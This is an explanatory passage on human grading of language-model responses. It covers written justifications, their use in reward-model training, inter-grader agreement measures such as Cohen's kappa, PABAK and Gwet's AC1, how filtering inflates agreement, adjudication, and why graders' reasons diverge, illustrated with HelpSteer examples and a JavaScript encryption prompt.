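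| | Label only | Label and excerpt | Excerpt, then review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one worker (two with review) | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy with five workers | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

McDonnell and colleagues measured accuracy against existing expert labels. They ignored the content of the excerpts when they compared the first two versions, so the improvement came purely from asking workers for an excerpt. They suggest that workers think harder when they have to support an answer, and that finding a believable excerpt for a random label takes as much effort as doing the job properly. Workers may also worry more about getting caught. Excerpts added little time for experienced workers, who averaged 29 seconds per page instead of 27.

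A professional grading project would probably gain less than these 15 points. Calling every page relevant would have been right 54% of the time, so 65% accuracy suggests a lot of careless work, and careless workers have the most room to improve. The groups may also have differed, because both versions paid five cents and the excerpts took longer at first, so workers in a hurry could have avoided them. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, checked part of this with the 43% of the data that they still had. Experienced workers did about three-quarters of the judgements in both versions, and both experienced and inexperienced workers were more accurate when they had to give excerpts. This makes experience an unlikely explanation, but the workers could still have differed in how careful they were.

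It's also uncertain how well the findings replicate. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd vs. Expert*, collected about 25,000 more judgements with reasons, and the 2020 paper reports that some results differed. For example, discarding judgements whose excerpts were unlike everyone else's raised the accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96% in the original data, but the same kind of filter lowered accuracy in the follow-up.

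A worker has to look at the page to find an excerpt to copy, but a grader can write "Response 1 is clearer and more helpful" after barely reading either response. The experiment is therefore better evidence for asking graders to quote the part of the response that breaks a constraint than for asking them for a general explanation.

Graders can't support every verdict with a quotation. Workers in the experiment could easily quote a passage that made a page relevant, but no single passage could prove that the whole page was irrelevant, and some of them just entered "N/A". Constraints have the same problem. If a response must avoid the letter "e", a grader can quote the word "near" to show a violation but can't quote anything to show compliance. A grader can quote a required section if it is there but not if it is missing. When no quotation is possible, the best a grader can do is state that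 they checked the whole response and found nothing.

The best argument for writing justifications that someone else can check is that reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. In one case, the first worker marked a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, while quoting a passage about dogs that needed a new home. The reviewer saw the contradiction and changed the label. A grader who writes "all four markers are lower-case" next to a verdict of no has probably made the same sort of mistake.

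Written reasons can also reveal an assumption. Another reviewer lowered the rating of an Australian dog rescue site because they suspected that the searcher was in the United States, although the search request didn't mention that country. The rating alone would not have shown that the reviewer had added a requirement.

### Justifications as training data

Justifications are expensive to collect, so it would be useful if reward models could learn from them. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 test on RewardBench, justifications mostly didn't help, though the results varied by task. The "Chat-Hard" part of RewardBench tests whether a model can tell a great response to a general prompt from a good one, and the "Reasoning" part covers mathematics and programming.

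| What the model learned to produce | Overall | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full justification, ending with the choice | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Only the sentence stating the preference | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Only the choice, "1" or "2" | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| A score for each response (conventional training) | 93.7 | 85.7 | 96.7 |

Another adjustment, which moves the model's internal settings further in the direction training had moved them, raised the best conventional result to 94.1.

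The model that wrote full justifications scored lower overall than the one that produced only the choice, but it did slightly better on Chat-Hard, which Wang and colleagues consider closest to their training data. Its lower scores came mostly from mathematics and programming, possibly because reasons written about general prompts don't carry over well to those subjects. Using up to three justifications per task instead of one raised the overall score from 86.1 to 88.1, almost entirely because of Chat-Hard. Wang and colleagues caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks and that the graders' justifications were free-form, so a larger or more structured collection could give a different result.

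Conventional training still did better in every category. Wang and colleagues suspect that comparing two responses in writing is harder than scoring each one. Another possible reason is that the justifications leave too much out. For example, a model trained on the reference justification for the oxygen list gets no explanation of what was wrong with the entry on exercise.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, in 2025, Wang and colleagues tried a method that doesn't need human justifications at all. The model reads the guidelines, writes its own reasoning and then predicts the two helpfulness ratings and the preference. Its reward depends only on how close those numbers are to the human ones:

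$$R = -100F - |h_1 - h_1^*| - |h_2 - h_2^*| - |p - p^*|$$

$h_1$ and $h_2$ are the predicted helpfulness ratings, $p$ is the predicted preference from −3 to 3, and the starred values come from the graders. $F$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose graders rated the two oxygen responses 4 and 2 and gave a preference of −3, meaning Response 1 is much better. A model that predicted 4, 3 and −2 would get a reward of −2, however good or bad its reasoning was.

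Models trained this way did better than conventional reward models trained on the same data, although the training took roughly 100 times as much computing. So reasoning before judging does seem to help, but the reasoning doesn't have to imitate what graders wrote. However, a model can get the right numbers for the wrong reasons, since nothing in the formula would penalize it. Human justifications are still useful for detecting this, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses the HelpSteer3 reasons to do so.

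### Justifications written with AI

All of this assumes that the graders wrote the justifications themselves. For HelpSteer3-Preference, both vendors took several measures to enforce the ban on using language models. Wang and colleagues don't describe the measures or estimate how many graders broke the rule, so the amount of AI-written text in the collection is unknown.

Some of the other rules may make the problem worse. Language models easily produce justifications with a fixed opening, no first-person statements and no grammatical mistakes, and such text is hard to recognize as AI-written. The grammar rule also gives graders who aren't confident writers a reason to ask a model for help. Having a model correct the grammar is fairly harmless if the grader has already judged the response. But if the model supplies the reasons, the justification describes the model's reading of the response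 and may mention problems the grader never noticed.

Asking a language model to write the justification could also change the grader's mind. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that people changed their ratings of how plausible an answer was after reading a language model's argument about it. The study used commonsense questions and deliberately showed people the arguments, so it doesn't measure how often graders consult a model. But a grader who asks one to justify "slightly better" and gets a persuasive paragraph about a serious error may well change the rating. If that happens often, comparing machine judges with these ratings will partly compare one language model with another.

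Projects could measure this directly by recording whether graders paste or type their justifications, although someone determined to cheat can retype a model's answer. They could also include a few responses with an error that popular language models are known to miss. If a grader repeatedly misses those errors and writes justifications that otherwise resemble the models', the project has good reason to check that grader's other work.

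## Measuring how far graders agree

Published kappas for graders of model responses range from below 0.3 to above 0.9. Some of this variation comes from how well the graders did their job, but kappa also depends on the formula used, how many constraints the responses satisfied, and whether the researchers removed any ratings before calculating it.

### From percentage agreement to kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two graders give the same label:

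$$P_o = \frac{\text{items with the same label}}{\text{all items}}$$

Suppose two graders judge the same 100 constraints:

| | Grader B: yes | Grader B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: yes | 78 | 7 | 85 |
| Grader A: no | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 86 of the 100 constraints, so percentage agreement is 86%. But they would often agree even if neither had read the responses. Each grader says yes 85% of the time. If they answered at random in those proportions, both would say yes on 72.25% of constraints (0.85 × 0.85) and no on 2.25% (0.15 × 0.15), so chance agreement, $P_e$, is 74.5%.

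Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the graders cover:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.45$$

Cohen's kappa treats all disagreements alike. That works for yes-or-no verdicts, but on a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 is a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of its size:

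$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of items that the first grader scored $i$ and the second scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A one-point difference counts as 1 and a four-point difference as 16. If no, partial and yes are scored as 0, 1 and 2, a disagreement between yes and no counts four times as much as one between yes and partial.

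| Measure | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Always worth giving, but only next to another measure |
| Cohen's kappa | Two graders, labels with no order or only two labels |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Two graders, an ordered scale |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more graders, unordered labels, the same number of graders for every item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of graders and any kind of scale, even with some ratings missing |

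Correlation is a poor substitute for a measure of agreement. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, points out that two graders' scores can correlate perfectly even when one grader consistently scores higher. For example, if one grader always gives a point less than the other, their scores correlate perfectly but never match.

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, and they usually call 0.45 "moderate". James notes that no thresholds are universally accepted and recommends publishing a confidence interval. In the example, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7, so 100 constraints are too few to tell fairly poor agreement from fairly good.

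### When most constraints are satisfied

Percentage agreement overstates how far graders agree when most verdicts are yes. If Grader B stopped reading and answered yes to everything, B would still agree with Grader A on the 85 constraints that A passed, so percentage agreement would drop only from 86% to 85%. Kappa would drop to 0, which is right, because B's verdicts would contain no information about which constraints failed.

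The original 86% also doesn't show where the graders disagree. Grader B agrees with 92% of Grader A's yes answers (78 of 85) but only 53% of A's no answers (8 of 15). The second figure matters more for a test meant to find broken constraints.

Kappa has a different problem. It depends heavily on the mix of verdicts, even when the number of disagreements stays the same:

| Both yes | Both no | Split evenly | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
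|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 43 | 14 | 86% | 50% | 0.72 |
| 78 | 8 | 14 | 86% | 74.5% | 0.45 |
| 85 | 1 | 14 | 86% | 85.3% | 0.05 |
| 86 | 0 | 14 | 86% | 87.0% | −0.08 |

Kappa also becomes unstable as chance agreement rises, because its formula divides by one minus chance agreement, which gets smaller. If the graders in the second row had both said no on two of the constraints they disagreed on, kappa would rise from 0.45 to 0.55. In the first row, the same change would raise it only from 0.72 to 0.76.

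Graders can agree often and still have a low kappa. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it is common in practice. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), people rated the form of legal summaries for a small sample of 28 legal issues. They gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but their weighted kappa was −0.11.

One response is to switch to a measure that is less sensitive to the mix. *RupeeBias* (2026) asked people whether translations into Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, were acceptable. Nearly all were, so the paper leaves out Cohen's kappa and reports prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK):

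$$\text{PABAK} = \frac{kP_o - 1}{k - 1}$$

where $k$ is the number of possible labels. With two labels this is simply $2P_o - 1$, or 0.72 for every row of the table above. Another option is Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement in a way that keeps the result high when one label dominates. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI, gives percentage agreement, kappa and AC1 side by side. Kappa was 0.000 on some of its tasks because one grader had used only the most common label.

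These alternatives are more stable, but they also miss the problem that kappa catches. This is how each measure scores the two careful graders, and how it scores Grader A paired with a Grader B who always says yes:

| | Two careful graders | B always says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 86% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.45 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

AC1 gives a higher score to the grader who isn't reading, so a low kappa is worth examining before blaming the paradox. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked labels in an analysis of how AI systems reason. They agreed 92.6% of the time, with a PABAK of 0.853 and a kappa of 0.067. The paper attributes the low kappa to the large share of labels marked correct. That is part of the explanation, but the figures also imply that when one expert rejected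 a label, another rejected it only about one time in ten. Either the errors were too rare to measure agreement on them, or the experts had different ideas of what an error was.

### How filtering raises the figure

For HelpSteer2-Preference, whose graders compared the general quality of two responses, Wang and colleagues report quadratic-weighted kappa at three stages:

| Stage | Pairs left | Weighted kappa |
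|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Roughly 10,000 | 0.489 |
| Keep the three closest ratings, drop pairs where these span more than two points | 9,125 | 0.843 |
| Drop pairs with an overall preference of zero | 7,118 | 0.878 |

The whole increase from the first row to the last comes from deleting ratings and pairs, since nobody regraded anything. The starting figure of 0.489 is close to the 0.43 that Dsouza and Kovatchev's students reached in their comparisons.

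Wang and colleagues give the example of a pair rated −3, −1, 2 and 3. One grader thinks Response 1 is much better, another thinks it is slightly better, and the other two prefer Response 2. The three closest ratings are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is dropped. If it had been kept, the average of those three ratings, 1.33, would have rounded to a slight preference for Response 2, even though the graders were evenly split.

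In other cases, the filter keeps the pair but removes the disagreement. With ratings of −3, 1, 2 and 3, it would keep the last three and record that Response 2 is better, with no trace of the grader who thought Response 1 was much better. The filter can never drop a pair with five usable ratings, because at least three graders must prefer the same response, and three ratings on the same side of the scale can't span more than two points. Two of the five graders could therefore call Response 1 much better and the pair could still look like a near-consensus for Response 2.

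Filtering can produce a high kappa even when graders choose at random. Suppose three graders each pick one of the six preferences at random for every pair. Their raw kappa would be about 0. If a researcher dropped every pair with a spread of more than two points, 28% of the pairs would be left, with a weighted kappa of 0.83. The scale has no zero, and if −1 and 1 were counted as one step apart, the kappa would be 0.76. The HelpSteer2-Preference graders clearly weren't guessing, but the evidence for that is the raw kappa of 0.489, and the filtered kappa of 0.843 adds very little to it.

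Wang and colleagues had good reason to filter their training data, since they wanted to avoid teaching a reward model preferences that the graders couldn't settle. The raw kappa measures how far the graders agreed, while the filtered kappa describes only the labels that the model learns from.

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, which they also calculated after removing outlying ratings and pairs whose ratings varied widely. It therefore measures agreement only among the remaining ratings, and two new graders hired for the same task would probably agree much less. The 0.878 they list for HelpSteer2-Preference is not quite comparable, because it excludes pairs with an overall preference of zero and the 0.890 includes them. With those pairs included, the HelpSteer2-Preference figure is 0.843, so agreement improved by more than the published comparison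 suggests.

In HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa is 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for multilingual ones, but the multilingual graders also gave milder preferences. When ratings cluster near the middle, graders would disagree less by chance, so the same gap between two graders lowers kappa more. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that this effect alone could explain the whole difference.

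### Five graders, nothing removed

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduces UPHELD, a dataset from the freelancing marketplace Upwork that keeps all disagreements between graders. Professional writers wrote conversations between a user and an assistant, and language models then wrote alternatives to individual turns. Five graders compared each alternative with the writer's own version. They rated how closely the content (five levels) and style (three levels) matched, and judged whether the alternative was a reasonable way to continue the conversation (yes or no). None of these judgements concerns a constraint from a prompt, and style in particular is a matter of taste.

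All five graders gave the same score on about 25% of the data points, and the average Cohen's kappa was 0.33. The 25% is better than it sounds, because full agreement among five people is hard to reach. If each grader independently gave the most common score 76% of the time, all five would give it about 25% of the time ($0.76^5 \approx 0.25$), but two graders would both give it about 58% of the time. Rates of full agreement are therefore comparable only between projects with the same number of graders.

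Keeping the disagreements in the data helps show where a machine judge is less reliable. Subasic and colleagues compared a judge's yes-or-no answers with the score that five graders chose most often. The judge matched that score about 76% of the time when only two graders agreed on it, and 93% when all five did. A researcher who tested the judge only on unanimous items would get a much better result, but would learn little about the items on which people need help.

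### Settling disagreements

Adjudication gives every item a final label without throwing any away. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, used it to check machine judges of long research reports written by AI systems. Each criterion describes a piece of knowledge that a report should cover, such as how two topics are related. Ten graders with PhD-level training judged 3,695 pairs of a report and a criterion, taken from 12 reports, in these steps:

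1. Two graders independently label the pair as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Neither sees the other's label or any machine judge's verdict.
2. If the labels match, that label is final.
3. If they differ, a third grader rereads the relevant passages, applies the same definitions and decides.

The kappa between the first two labels was 0.841. Huang and colleagues calculated it before the third grader stepped in, which is the right order because the final labels contain no disagreement to measure.

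The definitions probably helped graders agree. A report satisfies a criterion only if it states or clearly paraphrases the required knowledge, and mentioning the topic is not enough. Graders were also told to judge only what was in the report, without filling gaps from their own knowledge. This task is much closer to checking constraints than answering UPHELD's questions about style is, which may explain some of the gap between 0.841 and 0.33.

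If the first two graders used the three labels in similar proportions, a kappa of 0.841 means that they disagreed on at most about 390 of the 3,695 pairs. The third grader saw only those pairs, so any mistake that the first two both made on the other 3,300 or so was not corrected. The final label for each disputed pair depends on one person's judgement, and a second adjudicator might have decided some of them differently.

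Graders can also settle disputes by talking. For *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026), two volunteers scored 528 responses on safety, policy, usefulness, factual accuracy and overall quality. They then resolved 100 of them together, and the study averaged their separate scores for the rest. Discussion helps when one grader has overlooked something, such as a capital letter. But the more confident grader may win the argument. Letting a third person decide, without knowing who gave which label, avoids that.

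Averaging is often enough for scores on a long scale. Huang and colleagues had three experts rate 72 whole reports from 1 to 10 and used the mean, with no adjudication. A 6 and an 8 can reasonably be averaged to a 7, but a yes and a no on whether a response follows a lower-case instruction have no meaningful average.

### How many graders, and how much overlap

For yes-or-no verdicts, using two graders and bringing in a third only for disputes saves work. If the third grader decides without seeing the first two verdicts, the result is the same as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that match. In the example of 100 constraints, this takes 214 verdicts instead of 300.

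For ratings, the number depends on how consistent single graders are. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings, $\rho_k$, from the correlation between two graders' single ratings, $\rho_1$:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

*PainterBench* (2026), in which people rate drawings made by language models, uses it to plan how many ratings to collect. In an older collection of drawings, the correlation for creativity was 0.39, and averaging eight ratings raised the reliability to 0.84. Five ratings would have been enough to reach the benchmark's target of 0.75, but it collected 12 in case single raters were less consistent than expected.

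Averaging several ratings can be an alternative to filtering. If we use HelpSteer2-Preference's raw kappa of 0.489 in place of $\rho_1$, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.74 for the average of three ratings and about 0.83 for the average of five. Like a majority vote, averaging doesn't correct mistakes that all the graders share.

Contested judgements can need far more graders. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) looked for the best number of graders per item for comparing models reliably. On one measure, that number rose from 40 to 100 for a set of safety ratings, and from 9 to 20 for toxicity ratings, once the analysis accounted for each grader's habits across items. Checking for capital letters doesn't require 100 graders, but judging a constraint such as "make it funny" may be closer to these cases.

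Grading everything twice takes a lot of time, so many projects do it only for a sample. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing language models for fairness, has two people grade every response to one type of question, but only 25% of the items of a second type and 15% of a third. With 12 models, this still comes to 14,400 judgements, or about 576 hours of work. If agreement is good enough, the plan allows the 15% sample to shrink to 10%.

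When constraints are graded twice to measure agreement, the number of failures in the overlap matters more than the percentage of constraints it covers. MCJudgeBench's 10% overlap probably had only about ten failures. If 15% of constraints fail, a project needs to grade about 330 constraints twice to get 50 failures. It could reach 50 with fewer constraints by choosing weaker responses, but the resulting kappa would then apply to that weaker mix.

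It helps to have all the graders score the same small set of items and compare notes before the main work begins. The two volunteers in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* did this with 36 items and discussed how to interpret the rubric. A trial round can also reveal problems with the scale. Subasic and colleagues ran two paid pilots, in which graders found five levels of style confusing and struggled to say which of two reasonable responses was more reasonable. The final version has three levels for style and a yes-or-no judgment for reasonableness. Items from a trial round shouldn't count towards the published agreement, because the graders have already discussed them.

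### What to publish, and what papers leave out

For yes-or-no verdicts, the most useful thing to publish is the table of counts (78, 7, 7 and 8 in the example). It takes little space and lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer. Researchers should calculate agreement from the independent ratings, before any filtering, discussion or adjudication. If they filter afterwards, they should also report the agreement after filtering and the share of items they dropped. Readers also need the guidelines, the number of graders per item and the size of the overlap.

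Most papers give much less. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 grading and labelling tasks from 1,603 language-processing papers published between 2018 and 2025. The tasks range from marking names in a text to rating model responses.

| Detail | Share of tasks for which the paper gives it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited the graders | 90.4% |
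| Graders' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Guidelines, in enough detail to repeat the task | 34.1% |
| Graders' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Whether graders received training | 18.7% |

Of the tasks from 2022 onwards, 58% have no agreement measure, although this seems to include tasks with only one grader, where agreement can't be measured. About 76% have no description of how the researchers settled disagreements. Some of these projects may well have trained their graders and settled disagreements carefully without reporting it.

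The labels Gemini extracted matched the human reference labels 79.9% of the time on a test set of 72 tasks, about as often as two human readers matched each other (79.2%). Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute much of the human disagreement to papers that describe their procedures too vaguely.

Reporting has improved in some respects. Papers gave usable guidelines for 20% of tasks before 2022 and 40% since. But studies that use people to evaluate a model's output consistently report less than studies that build a dataset, particularly about recruitment, pay, training and quality control. The search terms favoured papers that mention human graders in the title or abstract, so the figures for the whole field may be worse.

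## Where graders' explanations differ

Kappa compares graders' scores but not their reasons. Two graders who both rate a response 3 out of 5 count as agreeing even if one objects to its length and the other to its accuracy. Their written justifications show whether they noticed the same things. When the scores differ, the justifications often show why.

### Four cases on one prompt

The download page for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the wider release that contains HelpSteer3-Preference, includes real justifications for a prompt with several constraints. The user wants a JavaScript program that encrypts text typed at the keyboard. The program must, in order, reverse the order of the words, reverse the letters within each word, insert "the first letter of each word" between each pair of letters, print the result and stop. The user says the program can assume a maximum of 20 words.

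Two language models each wrote a program. If the user types "big cat", Program 1 prints "ttatc ggigb". It reverses the whole input to get "tac gib", then inserts the first letter of each reversed word between that word's letters. Program 2 prints "tac gib" because it never inserts letters. Three graders explained their ratings of each program. In the table, they are A, B and C for Program 1 and D, E and F for Program 2, though they may be the same three people.

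| Grader | Program | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Partially helpful | It inserts the wrong letter |
| B | 1 | Slightly helpful | It leaves out all three encryption steps and doesn't enforce the 20-word limit |
| C | 1 | Mostly helpful | It is fully correct and enforces the limit, but "first letter" is ambiguous and the code should have a comment on that |
| D | 2 | Partially helpful | It never inserts the letters and doesn't check the limit |
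| E | 2 | Partially helpful | The encryption logic is incomplete |
| F | 2 | Partially helpful | It never inserts the letters, doesn't check the limit and explains itself at too much length |

D and F gave the same score for the same main reasons. F also correctly gave the number of the faulty line, 15.

D and E gave the same score for different reasons, since E mentions only the encryption. Adding the missing step would resolve E's objection, but D would still want a word-count check. NVIDIA has a clearer example from another conversation, in which a user asks for "<=" to become "<" in one line of a Python program. All three graders rated the response that reprints the whole program "better" than the one that gives only the corrected line. Two liked having the complete code. The third didn't mention completeness and wrote that the code produced the expected output.

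A and C both observed that Program 1 inserts the first letter of the reversed word, but they gave different scores. A calls this incorrect and expects the output "tcacc gbibb". C thinks the prompt allows the first letter of either the original or the reversed word. C has a point, because the insertion comes after the reversal, when the first letter of "tac" is t.

B and C gave different scores because they reported different things. According to B, Program 1 doesn't reverse the words, reverse the letters or insert anything. The program that NVIDIA published does all three, and it also rejects inputs of more than 20 words. B may have skimmed the code or seen a version that broke off early.

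### A procedure for reading disagreements

The first step is to line up the justifications by constraint and compare them with the response itself. For Program 1, the result looks like this:

| Constraint | A | B | C | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the words | – | Missing | Correct | Reverses them |
| Reverse the letters in each word | – | Missing | Correct | Reverses them |
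| Insert the first letter between each pair | Wrong letter | Missing | Correct, but ambiguous | Inserts the first letter of the reversed word |
| Maximum of 20 words | – | Not enforced | Enforced | Stops with an error above 20 |
| Comments in the code | – | – | Should explain the choice of letter | Has none |

Grader A's dashes are hard to interpret. A probably thought the reversals were fine, but a grader who hadn't checked them would have left dashes too.

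The second step is to sort each difference by its source. Looking for factual mistakes first helps, because a mistake can look like a strict opinion, as B's rating does to anyone who hasn't read the code.

| Source of the difference | How to recognize it | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed failure, or a report of one that isn't there | A grader's claim about the response is false | B on the reversed words | Correction |
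| Different reading of the constraint | Graders describe the response alike but disagree about what the prompt means | A and C on "the first letter" | A clearer rubric if the project can settle the meaning, otherwise keeping both verdicts |
| Different threshold | Graders share a reading but disagree about how close is close enough | 165 words for a "150-word paragraph" | A clearer rubric, with a margin or borderline examples |
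| Different weight | Graders give the same verdicts but different overall scores | One minds an extra list item more, the other capital letters | Keeping both scores, unless the guidelines rank the constraints |
| Criterion the prompt never set | The reason matches no constraint | D on the missing 20-word check | Removing it from the constraint score, and recording it separately if it is useful |

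The 20-word limit shows why a majority vote can't replace this procedure. The user wrote "You can assume", which means the program doesn't need to check the limit. But in four of the six comments (B, C, D and F), the graders treat the limit as something the program should enforce. A majority vote would therefore add a constraint that the user had explicitly waived.

Graders aren't always wrong to use criteria from outside the prompt, though. C wanted a comment in the code, which fits NVIDIA's guidelines for programming tasks. That preference can reasonably affect a helpfulness rating, but it shouldn't lower a satisfaction rate. The graders who preferred the complete Python program also went beyond the prompt, and many users would probably agree with them.

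Graders who share a written rubric can still disagree about where one level ends and the next begins. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people used a five-level rubric to label whether a language model had corrected its answer. They agreed on 68% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.54, and had trouble separating partial corrections from answers that were unchanged or worse. The paper attributes this to the rubric rather than the people, and uses a simpler two-way distinction for its results. That is a sensible fix, but two people are too few to show that others would have trouble with the same distinctions.

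*RubricBench* (2026) gives some support for rewriting rubrics. Two experienced people compared responses for 100 prompts, once with human-written criteria and once with criteria generated by a language model. They had difficulty with the generated criteria, and a machine judge's accuracy fell from 83% to 54%. Disagreement between graders may therefore come from poor criteria rather than careless grading.

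Some justifications are too vague to show why graders disagreed. Three graders also compared the two encryption programs, and all preferred Program 1, one slightly, one clearly and one strongly. The first wrote that Program 1 "needs some improvements", the second that it had possible minor improvements, and the third that it followed the instruction accurately and thoroughly. None of them named a constraint, so their preferences could differ in strength because they read "first letter" differently, weighted the constraints differently or overlooked a failure.

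Discussion between graders can also hide why they disagreed. For *RubricEval* (2026), two people independently judged whether responses satisfied individual criteria in 506 cases where machine judges had disagreed, then settled their own conflicts by discussion. *RubricEval* notes that an ambiguous response or criterion can produce borderline cases, but a single final label doesn't show whether one person missed something or both had a defensible reading. Graders could record the reason next to the label in a few words.

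### Ten causes of diverging preferences

In *Diverging Preferences*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why graders prefer different responses to the same prompt. This team, which is separate from the CFBench team, includes three of the researchers who built the HelpSteer collections. The graders were judging general quality, and many of the prompts set few or no explicit constraints.

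The study uses two collections of response pairs. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs, each with four judgements. Its graders chose a response or a tie, and said whether their preference was slight or significant. The study's version of HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, because Zhang and colleagues restored pairs that NVIDIA had left out for high disagreement. Its graders rated each response for helpfulness, so Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the difference between the ratings.

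A pair of responses counted as diverging if graders preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. This applied to 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Graders had significant preferences in both directions for 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues examined 100 diverging pairs from each collection and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each collection. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages below total more than 100. The last column relates each cause to prompts with explicit constraints.

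| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Bearing on explicit constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | Direct: graders read a constraint differently |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Only if the prompt sets a length |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% | Only if the prompt sets a layout |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Only if the prompt asks for a style |
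| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% | Only if the prompt indicates a level or audience |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% | Usually none |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Some: one response attempts a task that the other calls impossible |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Some: a refusal breaks most constraints but may be right |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Usually none |
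| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% | Direct: a grader misses a failure or gives it less weight |

The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which refers to a database program, is underspecified because "pretend" can be read in more than one way. One response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other prints a command prompt and waits.

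Verbosity is the most common reason graders' explanations differ, but it would matter much less if prompts set a length. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and gets 356 words from one model and 53 from another. Graders can reasonably prefer either. If the user had asked for fewer than 100 words, the longer response would have broken a constraint.

A style constraint leaves more room for taste. Another user asks for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Both responses attempt the style, with phrases such as "mumbling pot" and "kitchen-bramble". Graders could agree that both satisfy the constraint and still disagree about which imitates the poem better.

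The three researchers shared a list of definitions but agreed only moderately on the causes of graders' disagreements, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. This kappa counts two sets of causes as matching only if they are identical. Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than grading mistakes. They report that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. The study does show that graders often have a sensible reason to differ, but it is weaker evidence that mistakes are rare. Its "errors" class covers errors in the responses, and the list has no category for a grader who misread something or clicked the wrong button. Nearly any two responses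 also differ in length or layout, so someone looking for a reasonable cause can usually find one. Someone who saw only B's score could easily mistake B's false report about Program 1 for a dislike of its style.

### Same label, different reasoning

The most careful research on how explanations differ comes from another task, sentence inference. Labellers read a statement (the premise) and decide whether a second statement is true, false or undetermined given the first. The task has no constraints or responses to grade, but labellers explain their choice in a sentence or two, much as graders do, so the studies can show how closely labels and reasons are related.

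Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted more than 3,300 such explanations from two collections, LiveNLI and VariErr, into eight types of reasoning. They then compared the explanations of four labellers from each collection. When all four gave the same label, pairs of explanations used the same type of reasoning 76% of the time in VariErr and 62% in LiveNLI. When the four labellers used all three labels between them, the figures were 50% in VariErr and 54% in LiveNLI. Agreement on a label is therefore a weak sign that people reasoned alike, particularly in LiveNLI.

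One of the items has the same four cases as the encryption prompt. In its premise, an author began with some hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency. The second statement is that the hunches weren't realistic. One labeller chose "undetermined" because the premise doesn't specify whether they were realistic. A second made the same observation but chose "false". A third chose "false" because, they argued, the author had evidence for the hunches. The second labeller's reasoning was closer to the first's than to the third's, although the second and third chose the same label.

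Hong and colleagues also found that similar reasoning predicted agreement on the label better than the other way round. The reasoning categories probably explain part of this. The "absence of mention" category is mostly used with the label "undetermined", so two people who both use it will usually choose the same label.

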